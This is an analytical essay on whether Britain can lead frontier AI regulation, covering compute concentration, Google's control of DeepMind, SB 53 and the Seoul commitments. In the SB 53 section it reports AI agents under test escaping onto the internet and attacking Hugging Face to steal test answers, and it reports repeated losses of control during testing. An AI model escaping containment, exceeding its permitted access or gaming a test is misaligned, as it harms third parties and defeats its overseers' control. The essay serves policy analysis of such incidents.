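# Whether a single country can lead the regulation of frontier AI when a few firms build it

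## Where frontier AI is built and what it means for a country to lead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the firms that build them. These firms are few and nearly all American or Chinese, so most governments that worry about the models have no domestic developer to regulate. The United Kingdom is unusual because Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory, has its headquarters in London. The British government also runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for dangerous abilities and is well regarded abroad, but Britain has no law on frontier AI. Can a country in that position set safety rules, or at least expectations, that others follow?

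Ministers and MPs argued publicly about this at the end of 2026. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that no single country could pass a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Reynolds's main worry was that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also opposed a legal duty to have outsiders test models before release. In the interview, covered in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

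Less than three weeks earlier, a committee of MPs had reached the opposite conclusion. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any statutory power to examine a model or halt its deployment, and recommends legislation among other remedies. The committee accepts Reynolds's premise that most advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. But its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

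The government's position is less settled than the Reynolds interview suggests. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers who presented Britain as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go. The same month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill. The clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

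### The firms and their owners

The best available measure of who is at the frontier is compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, expresses it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five laboratories at the end of 2025, including what they used for research, for training and for running finished models for customers.

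| Laboratory | Host country | Owner | Compute in use (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | No parent company | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | Google (United States) | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | United States | No parent company | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States | Meta (United States) | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
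| SpaceXAI | United States | SpaceX (United States) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

A laboratory's host country here is where it has its main staff and offices, whoever owns it. Only DeepMind has a host outside the United States, and it accounts for about a quarter of the five laboratories' combined compute. No laboratory in the table has a parent outside the United States. The compute ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that outsiders cannot tell which had more.

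The table has no Chinese rows because Epoch's researchers started with the American industry, which they know better. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers too, with fewer chips but competitive models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and DeepSeek are among the best known. Both publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days such models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly reports that in September the four top-ranked models were closed and the next four were open.

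China is close behind the United States in AI capability but much further behind in AI revenue and data centre capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, and a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

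American models held the top places for capability in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on Epoch's combined index of benchmark results, with 174 points, five more than the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI judged in May, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that DeepMind trailed both companies at agentic coding, where a model carries out programming tasks by itself, but was still competitive.

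How concentrated the industry looks depends on whether one counts chips by country or by owner. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the shares at 75% and 15% for the largest machines, with Britain, Germany and Japan in marginal roles, though its dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from companies like these.

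According to Epoch AI, however, the five laboratories in the table together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, because much of it goes to recommender systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI. "A few firms build it" is therefore a fair description of frontier models but not of AI in general.

A newcomer is also unlikely to change the list soon. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A government without a frontier laboratory on its soil would have to find money on that scale to have one under its own law.

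### DeepMind, a British laboratory with an American owner

Britain does have a frontier AI developer on its soil, Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it as DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, calls it the most influential British AI company. It first built programs that played games, because a game is a well-defined challenge in a closed setting. Its AlphaGo system later beat the world champion at Go, which helped spur Chinese investment in AI. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

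The sale separated the laboratory's host country, Britain, from its parent's home country, the United States, whose law governs the company that owns and controls the laboratory. The two are usually the same. Google owns around a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it gives about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business and some of the rest to internal uses such as recommendations. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets somewhat less than half of the total. Google, a company in California, decides how large that share is, even though the people who design the models work in London, where British ministers can contact them directly.

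### Five things that leading can mean

Politicians who say their country will lead on AI rarely explain what they mean, and "lead" can refer to at least five kinds of influence.

One way a country can lead is through rule copying (scholars call it de jure diffusion), where other governments adopt a law similar to its own. Brazil's 2018 data protection law is a standard example, since it closely follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

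Worldwide compliance, or de facto diffusion, occurs when firms apply one country's rule everywhere because that is cheaper than keeping separate versions. Other countries don't have to adopt the rule themselves. The EU required phones on its market to have a USB-C charging socket, and Apple put one on every iPhone 15, including those it sold in countries with no such rule.

A country can also help to establish a norm, meaning a shared expectation about proper conduct that holds without legal penalty. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles of this kind in May 2019. Britain sat on the working groups that developed them, and Ritchie and colleagues note that British government guidance still drew on them in 2023. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, similarly called for testing before release to become the norm, shortly before Reynolds said that it should not become a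 legal duty.

Shared testing practice is a narrower, more technical form of influence. Government bodies in several countries test models with the same methods and rely on one another's results, so whoever devised the methods has some say in what counts as a dangerous model. In 2024, for instance, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before its release.

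The last is convening, which means bringing the parties together. Britain did this at Bletchley Park in 2023 with the first international AI Safety Summit. Five years earlier, a House of Lords committee had proposed a summit in London, which it hoped would take place by the end of 2019. According to Ritchie and colleagues, 27 countries attended the Bletchley summit, and it produced the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China.

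A country can lead in some of these ways and fail in others. A summit host may never write a rule that anyone copies, while the EU changed the charging socket on phones even in places where no official had asked for it. Convening a summit takes diplomatic standing and good timing, whereas getting firms to comply worldwide takes a market too valuable for them to leave.

### Telling influence from coincidence

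A country has led, in any of these senses, if firms or governments acted differently than they would have without it. This test rules out most of what governments offer as evidence of leadership.

Announcing leadership does not count as leading, because an announcement is not evidence that anyone abroad did anything. British governments of two parties made such announcements over eight years. Theresa May's government declared in 2017 that Britain would "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence". Boris Johnson told the UN General Assembly in 2019 that the country was already "a global leader in ethical and responsible technology", a claim that Ritchie and colleagues observe did not immediately turn into policy. His technology secretary spoke in 2021 of a chance to "set the global path for digital regulation", and in January 2025 a Labour successor wrote of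 Britain's "particular responsibility to provide global leadership".

Regulating early is weak evidence that a country led others, because two governments may pass similar rules in response to the same event. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was such an event for nearly every government at once. Wording that one legislature took from another is better evidence of copying. Evidence that a rule influenced firms would include a product that changed when the rule took effect, or a company that gave the rule as its reason for a change.

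Even the good cases are mixed. Apple had already put USB-C on its laptops and tablets, and might have switched the iPhone without EU pressure. If so, the EU mostly changed the date, which still counts as leading, but for less. At Bletchley, those governments would almost certainly not have signed that text in that month without the British invitation, so the summit succeeded as an act of convening. The signatures don't show whether any laboratory then handled a model differently.

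A country can also influence frontier AI without passing a law or attracting press coverage. For example, its testers may find a flaw in a model before release, which the developer then quietly fixes.

Pessimistic predictions about regulation need evidence as much as boasts about leadership do. When Reynolds warned that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it passed a law, he was predicting how American firms would respond. Evidence for that prediction could include cases where firms withheld a product from a country because of its rules, and how long they withheld it.

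### The argument for national leadership

Few advocates set out the whole case for a host country's leadership in one place. Put together from its parts, and stated as strongly as it will bear, it goes like this:

1. Hosting gives power. A government can question, inspect and if necessary compel a laboratory whose staff and offices are on its territory.
2. Few firms are easy to reach. A regulator who has to deal with half a dozen developers can know each of them well, which would be hopeless with thousands.
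3. The market matters. Firms want to sell to the country's businesses and public services, and will accept reasonable conditions sooner than leave.
4. Expertise earns deference. Firms and foreign governments listen to a state whose own specialists understand the models.
5. Others will follow. Once one credible country has shown that a rule is workable, other governments adopt it or firms extend it.

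If all this is true, a country such as Britain can shape how firms build and release frontier AI well beyond its borders.

The first four premises are independent because each concerns a separate source of leverage. An opponent who refutes the premise about hosting, for example, must still answer those about the market and expertise. The fifth premise is needed to extend the argument beyond Britain, since the other four alone might make the product safer only for British users.

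Hosting gives Britain a hold over only one of the five laboratories in Epoch's table, and that laboratory has an American parent company. The developers are few, as the argument requires, but that doesn't help a regulator who has no jurisdiction over most of them. Ritchie and colleagues, who favour a British regulator for the most advanced AI, acknowledge that the country lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. A defender can reply that Britain need not act alone. It holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has already asked for evidence on how to use that year to secure a global convention on AI safety.

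The argument is also in tension with itself, because AISI's knowledge of the newest models depends on access that firms grant voluntarily. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials fear that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. If they are right, a government that used its legal power over the firms would lose some of the expertise that makes others listen to it. Reynolds's own warning challenges the premise about the market. If a developer would rather withhold a model from Britain than submit it to a compulsory test, the British market gives the government no leverage, and Byrne's plan to set terms for whatever AI is sold there fails.

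## What power a government gains from hosting a laboratory

The argument for national leadership begins with the claim that a government can question, inspect and compel a laboratory in its territory. But a laboratory is rarely all in one place. It consists of staff and premises, a local subsidiary that employs the staff, a parent company that owns the subsidiary, the computers on which the firm trains its models, and the model weights. The weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and they amount to the finished model. These parts can be in different countries, and each gives the government there a different kind of power over the laboratory.

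| Part of hosting | What a government can do with it | How easily the firm can move it | Where DeepMind's is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and premises | Search offices, question employees, set employment and visa rules | Slowly, and some people will leave instead | Mainly London, with more of the leadership in California |
| Local subsidiary | Demand records, impose fines, order changes to its business | Quickly, by rewriting contracts | Britain |
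| Parent's legal seat | Block or approve restructuring, sue the company that makes the decisions | Rarely, and at some cost | United States |
| Training computers | Inspect the site, limit its power supply, regulate the training | Easily if the firm has chips elsewhere | Probably mostly the United States |
| Model weights | Require security, restrict exports, order deletion | Almost instantly, by copying | Google's own servers |

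Most of these powers require legislation, and Parliament has granted few of them. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, can demand documents from a company and search its offices with a warrant. Competition officials can also demand documents, and a 1998 law protects employees who report a danger to the public. Officials could learn a good deal about a model this way. But no British statute lets them halt a deployment on safety grounds, so to stop a model's release they would have to show that it broke some general law, such as the rules on personal data.

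A local subsidiary gives a government less power than its revenue suggests. DeepMind's British company reported £826 million of turnover for 2020, but it earned that money by doing research for other companies in Google's group. A regulator that fined it would be fining a supplier whose only important customer is its owner. Firms can also move business out of a subsidiary without moving any staff. In 2018, shortly before the EU's new data protection law took effect, Facebook changed its terms of service to move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent.

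A host government gains even less power from having a model's weights in the country. The weights fit on a few hard drives, and Google can copy them between data centres over its own network. If British officials seized a copy in London, Google would still have the others.

### Google's control of DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board, and DeepMind later declined to say who sat on it. The laboratory's managers later sought more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

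Britain had a stake in those talks because a non-profit with its legal seat in London would have answered to British courts for how it used its assets, and Google could not simply have reorganised it. A subsidiary lacks that protection because its parent owns the shares and chooses the directors.

DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, which was based at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, seemed at first to favour London, because Demis Hassabis ran the combined laboratory. But keeping researchers on two continents complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Google responded by gathering its AI leaders in Mountain View. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved there earlier in 2026, took charge of AI research and operations that August. Sebastian Borgeaud,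 who heads an important coding project, also moved from Britain. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became DeepMind's chairman, staying in London to work on strategy.

*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several Google engineers saw power moving from London to Mountain View and DeepMind losing its separation from its parent company. A Google spokesperson replied that London remained central and that DeepMind kept its research autonomy. Both accounts could be right, because a laboratory can keep control of its research while losing control of its product. For a government worried about frontier models, the product decisions matter more, because they determine what goes into Gemini (Google's main AI model), how much testing it gets and when it comes out. Kavukcuoglu now makes many of those decisions in California and reports directly to Google's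 chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

Google did not need British permission for any of this, but it did lose people. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers, left earlier in the year to found a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed capital. A country may therefore keep some of its researchers when a laboratory's leadership moves away, but that does not give it another company on Google's scale. Ineffable's seed capital is about a ninth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

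### What ministers could have done about the 2014 sale

Ministers had almost no way to stop Google from buying DeepMind. The Enterprise Act 2002 let them intervene in a merger on national security grounds, but in most cases only if the target had more than £70 million of British turnover or the deal added to a 25% share of some market. DeepMind had very little revenue and no product on sale.

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone who buys more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors must notify the government and wait for clearance. A deal that goes ahead without clearance is void. Ministers can also call in deals in other sectors for review up to five years after they happen. They can block a purchase, unwind it or attach conditions, which for a laboratory could include keeping certain research or intellectual property in Britain.

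It is less clear whether DeepMind would have had to notify anyone. AI is one of the 17 sectors, but the definition covers only AI used for identifying or tracking things, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. In 2014 DeepMind was known for programs that taught themselves to play Atari games. Ministers could still have called in the deal if they could point to a risk to national security, but losing a promising company is not enough by itself. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A similar case against a buyer from Britain's closest ally would have been much harder to make.

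The Act cannot undo the 2014 sale either, because it does not apply to deals completed before 12 November 2020. It also concerns changes of control, so Google could move its AI leadership to California without triggering it.

Blocking the sale might also have left Britain with less to host. DeepMind needed more money and computing power than any British investor was offering, and its founders could have taken jobs in California. A more careful government would probably have allowed the purchase with conditions, which would have given Britain a written agreement with Google to enforce. It has no such agreement today.

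### Where Google trains Gemini, and whether anyone could train it in Britain

Google's technical reports on Gemini describe training on the company's own chips in several data centres, but do not name the countries. Most of the sites are probably in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

In the autumn of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went further and argued that nobody could build such a model in Britain. He told an audience at the Labour Party conference that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese reports that Narayan used this as a reason not to legislate, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

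Narayan has a point about infrastructure. Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which provide about a third of one per cent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. That is enough for smaller developers. Cosine, a British AI company, used Isambard-AI to train a model entirely in the UK, according to DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty*. But Isambard-AI is too small to train a model on the scale of Gemini.

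His legal claim is weaker. John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train in Britain on material that it owns or has licensed. Faegre Drinker's *Copyright and AI in the UK* (2026) advises that unlicensed copying during training infringes copyright unless a statutory exception applies. Buyers said that even then, the usual consequence is a civil lawsuit by the owner of the work. So a firm would not be prohibited from training a frontier model in Britain, but it would face a large bill for licences or a large risk of being sued.

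The copyright rules also stop at the border. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the London-based company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court for copying photographs to train the model. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK, and it dropped the claim. The court therefore could not consider how the company had trained its model, even though the company had its headquarters in Britain. Getty continued with a narrower argument, that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, and lost in November 2025. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that an appeal was due before December, and that the government was leaving it to the courts to decide whether British copyright law can apply to models trained abroad. Chambers and Partners' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) warns that training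 done wholly outside the country may be difficult to challenge in British courts.

Copyright law is thus the closest Britain has come to testing how firms react when it regulates AI training, and they seem to have responded by training elsewhere. The think tank Onward claims in *Permission to Learn* that major developers, including British ones, train abroad because British law lacks a clear exemption for commercial training. *The UK's copyright laws will hobble its AI ambitions*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, similarly blames the law for Stability AI's decision to process its data in the United States. Both argue for looser rules, and America's cheaper energy and far larger supply of chips would have drawn developers there anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the movement is due to copyright. Still, firms could also avoid a British safety rule that applied only to training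 in Britain by training elsewhere, and such a rule would barely affect Google.

The government also seems unsure whether to keep the copyright rules as they are. It had favoured letting developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out, but in March 2026 it dropped that as its preferred option. In October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister that the government had yet to say what it would do instead, and asked which department was now responsible (*AI and copyright*, 2026).

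### Patient data at the Royal Free hospital

British regulators have investigated DeepMind's conduct in one prominent case, which concerned patient records. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals, began to give DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients without properly telling them. DeepMind used the records to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury.

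The Information Commissioner ruled in July 2017 that this had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. She held the trust responsible and made no finding against DeepMind. Under the Act, the trust was the data controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and DeepMind was only a processor acting on its instructions. The trust had relied on patients' implied consent to the use of their records for their own care, but the Commissioner did not accept that such consent covered testing an app on people who mostly had no kidney injury.

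She did not fine the trust or order it to stop using Streams. The trust signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the work, assess the effects on privacy and commission an outside audit. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data, and it replaced the original contract with a more detailed one. In 2023 the High Court dismissed a claim against Google and DeepMind on behalf of the patients, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision the following year.

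The regulator changed what happened in a British hospital, but she would have had the same authority if the developer had been in California, because that authority came from the patients and their records. DeepMind's London office may have made talks with the company easier, but it gave officials little say over what the company did next. In 2018 Google announced that it was taking over Streams and the team behind it, and the reorganisation also ended the panel of independent reviewers that DeepMind had set up for its health work.

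### Ireland and the WhatsApp fine

Hosting subsidiaries has given Ireland some regulatory power. Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft run much of their European business from there. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, the regulator in the country of its main establishment. For these companies that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, so a country of about five million people leads investigations on behalf of the EU's roughly 450 million.

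Hosting a company's office does not by itself make a country its lead regulator. When France's data protection regulator fined Google €50 million in January 2019, its Irish counterpart accepted that it was not then Google's lead authority, because the company's Dublin office did not yet have the power to decide how Google used the data. Britain would have difficulty meeting the same test for Gemini now that Google has moved so many decisions about it from London to Mountain View.

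Other national regulators can overrule the lead authority. After investigating, it sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. If it rejects their objections, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit. The board votes, and the lead authority's final decision must follow the result.

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, went through the whole procedure. In 2018 Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating whether the company had told people clearly enough how it used their data and shared it with other Meta companies. Its draft decision proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and eight other regulators objected. In July 2021 the European Data Protection Board sided with them on several points, found further infringements and told the commission to reconsider the amount, taking into account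 the turnover of the whole group. The final fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times what the Irish regulator had proposed.

The Irish regulator may have grown too close to the firms that employ so many people in Dublin, or it may have read the law, in good faith, more narrowly than other EU regulators did. Either way, countries that did not host WhatsApp made the penalty tougher, which they could do because the EU had given them a vote.

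The Irish commission can also act quickly on AI when it chooses. In August 2024 it went to the High Court in Dublin over X's use of public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using a batch of posts from European users, but the agreement did not cover users elsewhere. Ireland's authority extends only as far as the EU law behind it. Britain, outside the EU, has no comparable law that would make it the lead regulator for any other country.

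### California and SB 53

California, unlike Britain, is home to the headquarters of the companies that own the laboratories. In September 2025 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, wherever they trained it, and imposes stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Google easily qualifies, so the models that DeepMind's researchers design in London fall under a Californian statute on catastrophic risk, but not under any British one.

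California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model, and give employees a way to report dangers anonymously. According to the National Law Review, it must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing, it must also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

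California's SB 53 lets firms decide what counts as good practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence about risks before anyone writes stricter rules, and reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, which the governor then had amended to follow California's. This is good evidence that American states copy each other's rules, but it doesn't show that other countries do.

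SB 53's first serious test went badly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cyber security test, and Mission Local reports that about 700 of them took part. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, but Jonathan Snow, an official in the state's emergency office, told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law.

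Legislators had helped bring this about. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had earlier proposed a broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considers the narrower approach a mistake. The Next Web reported that even OpenAI, which had once fought the law, asked California to toughen it.

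California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack, subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and sued the company in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are both much older than frontier AI. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from.

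The suit also suggests how much a host can learn by compelling disclosure. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also complains that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and heavily edited messages. These are allegations that no court has ruled on. But a British minister who wanted to know the number of incidents could only ask OpenAI for it.

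California had already used its position in 2025, when OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, needed clearance to restructure from the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the plan in return for a binding agreement. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, the agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. British officials might have gained similar power over DeepMind if Google had agreed to the non-profit structure in 2021.

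### Power and familiarity

A government gains the most power from hosting the parent company's legal seat, because the people who make the decisions are there and a court can compel them. Companies do move their seats, as SpaceX did from Delaware to Texas in 2024, but American tax law makes it expensive to leave the country. Large data centres would also give a host some power, since they take years to build and are impossible to hide, but Britain has too few for a firm to depend on them.

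Britain mostly has DeepMind's staff and premises. As a result, ministers know Hassabis, and the civil service can hire people who have built frontier models. A government that hears about a problem early through these contacts can prepare for it, but it still has to persuade the firm to act. The person at DeepMind it would most need to persuade now works in California.

The inspection power that the government proposed for its cyber security bill would not depend on Britain hosting a laboratory, but it would be easiest to enforce against companies with staff and offices there. DeepMind would be the obvious place to start, and Google could respond by moving more of its work to Mountain View.

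## Whether a small number of firms makes regulation easier or harder

An inspector with the powers that ministers proposed for the cyber security bill would have few companies to visit. A small British team could learn who decides on a release at each company and what the company tests beforehand. Bank supervisors work this way with the largest lenders, whereas food inspectors have hundreds of thousands of kitchens to cover and can only check a sample of them.

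A government can also reach an agreement with much of the industry quickly. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced in one speech that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. In October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on a single panel. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reported that the committee had just heard from former employees who left two of those companies over safety.

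These companies can afford to comply, too. If a law obliged Anthropic to employ a hundred more safety testers at a million dollars a year each, the testers would cost about a quarter of one per cent of what it now spends on compute and infrastructure. The same law would put most start-ups out of business, which is one reason large firms sometimes welcome regulation.

But each firm has more bargaining power when there are few of them. If one restaurant closes rather than accept an inspection, its customers eat elsewhere. If one of the three leading AI companies withheld its models from Britain, businesses there would lose access to a large share of the most capable models, and the company would know that when it negotiated. Reynolds's fear of losing access makes sense only in an industry this concentrated.

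Frontier AI companies know far more about their models than any regulator does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, notes that OpenAI's outside testers finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use". OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Hardly anyone outside these companies has trained a frontier model, so a regulator that wants people with that experience must hire them from the industry, usually for much less money, and will probably lose some of them back to it.

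### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea tried to bring frontier AI developers under one agreement at their joint summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises. The signatories listed in the UK government press release include all five laboratories in Epoch AI's compute table. The others were Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and Inflection AI from North America, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

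Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to explain how the company would measure severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below these thresholds. The signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment, to report publicly on what their models can do, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment.

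The commitments gave the companies a lot of discretion. Companies set their own thresholds and have to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". They may also change their frameworks if they publish their reasons. Information too sensitive to publish should go to trusted bodies such as a company's home government, defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, so although Britain helped to negotiate the commitments, they did not entitle it to hear first about models designed in London.

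### What the audits found

On 19 February 2025, soon after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. By December four more companies had signed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve with published policies, ten of them among the original sixteen.

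Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they were already doing what this part of the pledge required. The other seven original signatories published theirs afterwards, several of them in the days before the Paris summit. That timing is good evidence that the pledge led these seven to publish frameworks, though not that it changed their practices.

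*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about decisions as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

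Low scores are partly a result of the standard used, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices and frontier AI has had a few years. Stelling and her co-authors also scored the companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. But they calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the companies could do much better without inventing new practices.

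The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 audit is the newest. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table combines their grades with the institute's findings on the Seoul commitments. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
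| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Yes | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F (0.33) |

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments does little to predict its score. Signatories received both the highest and lowest scores, and Alibaba, which did not sign, scored almost the same as Z.ai, which did. Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline.

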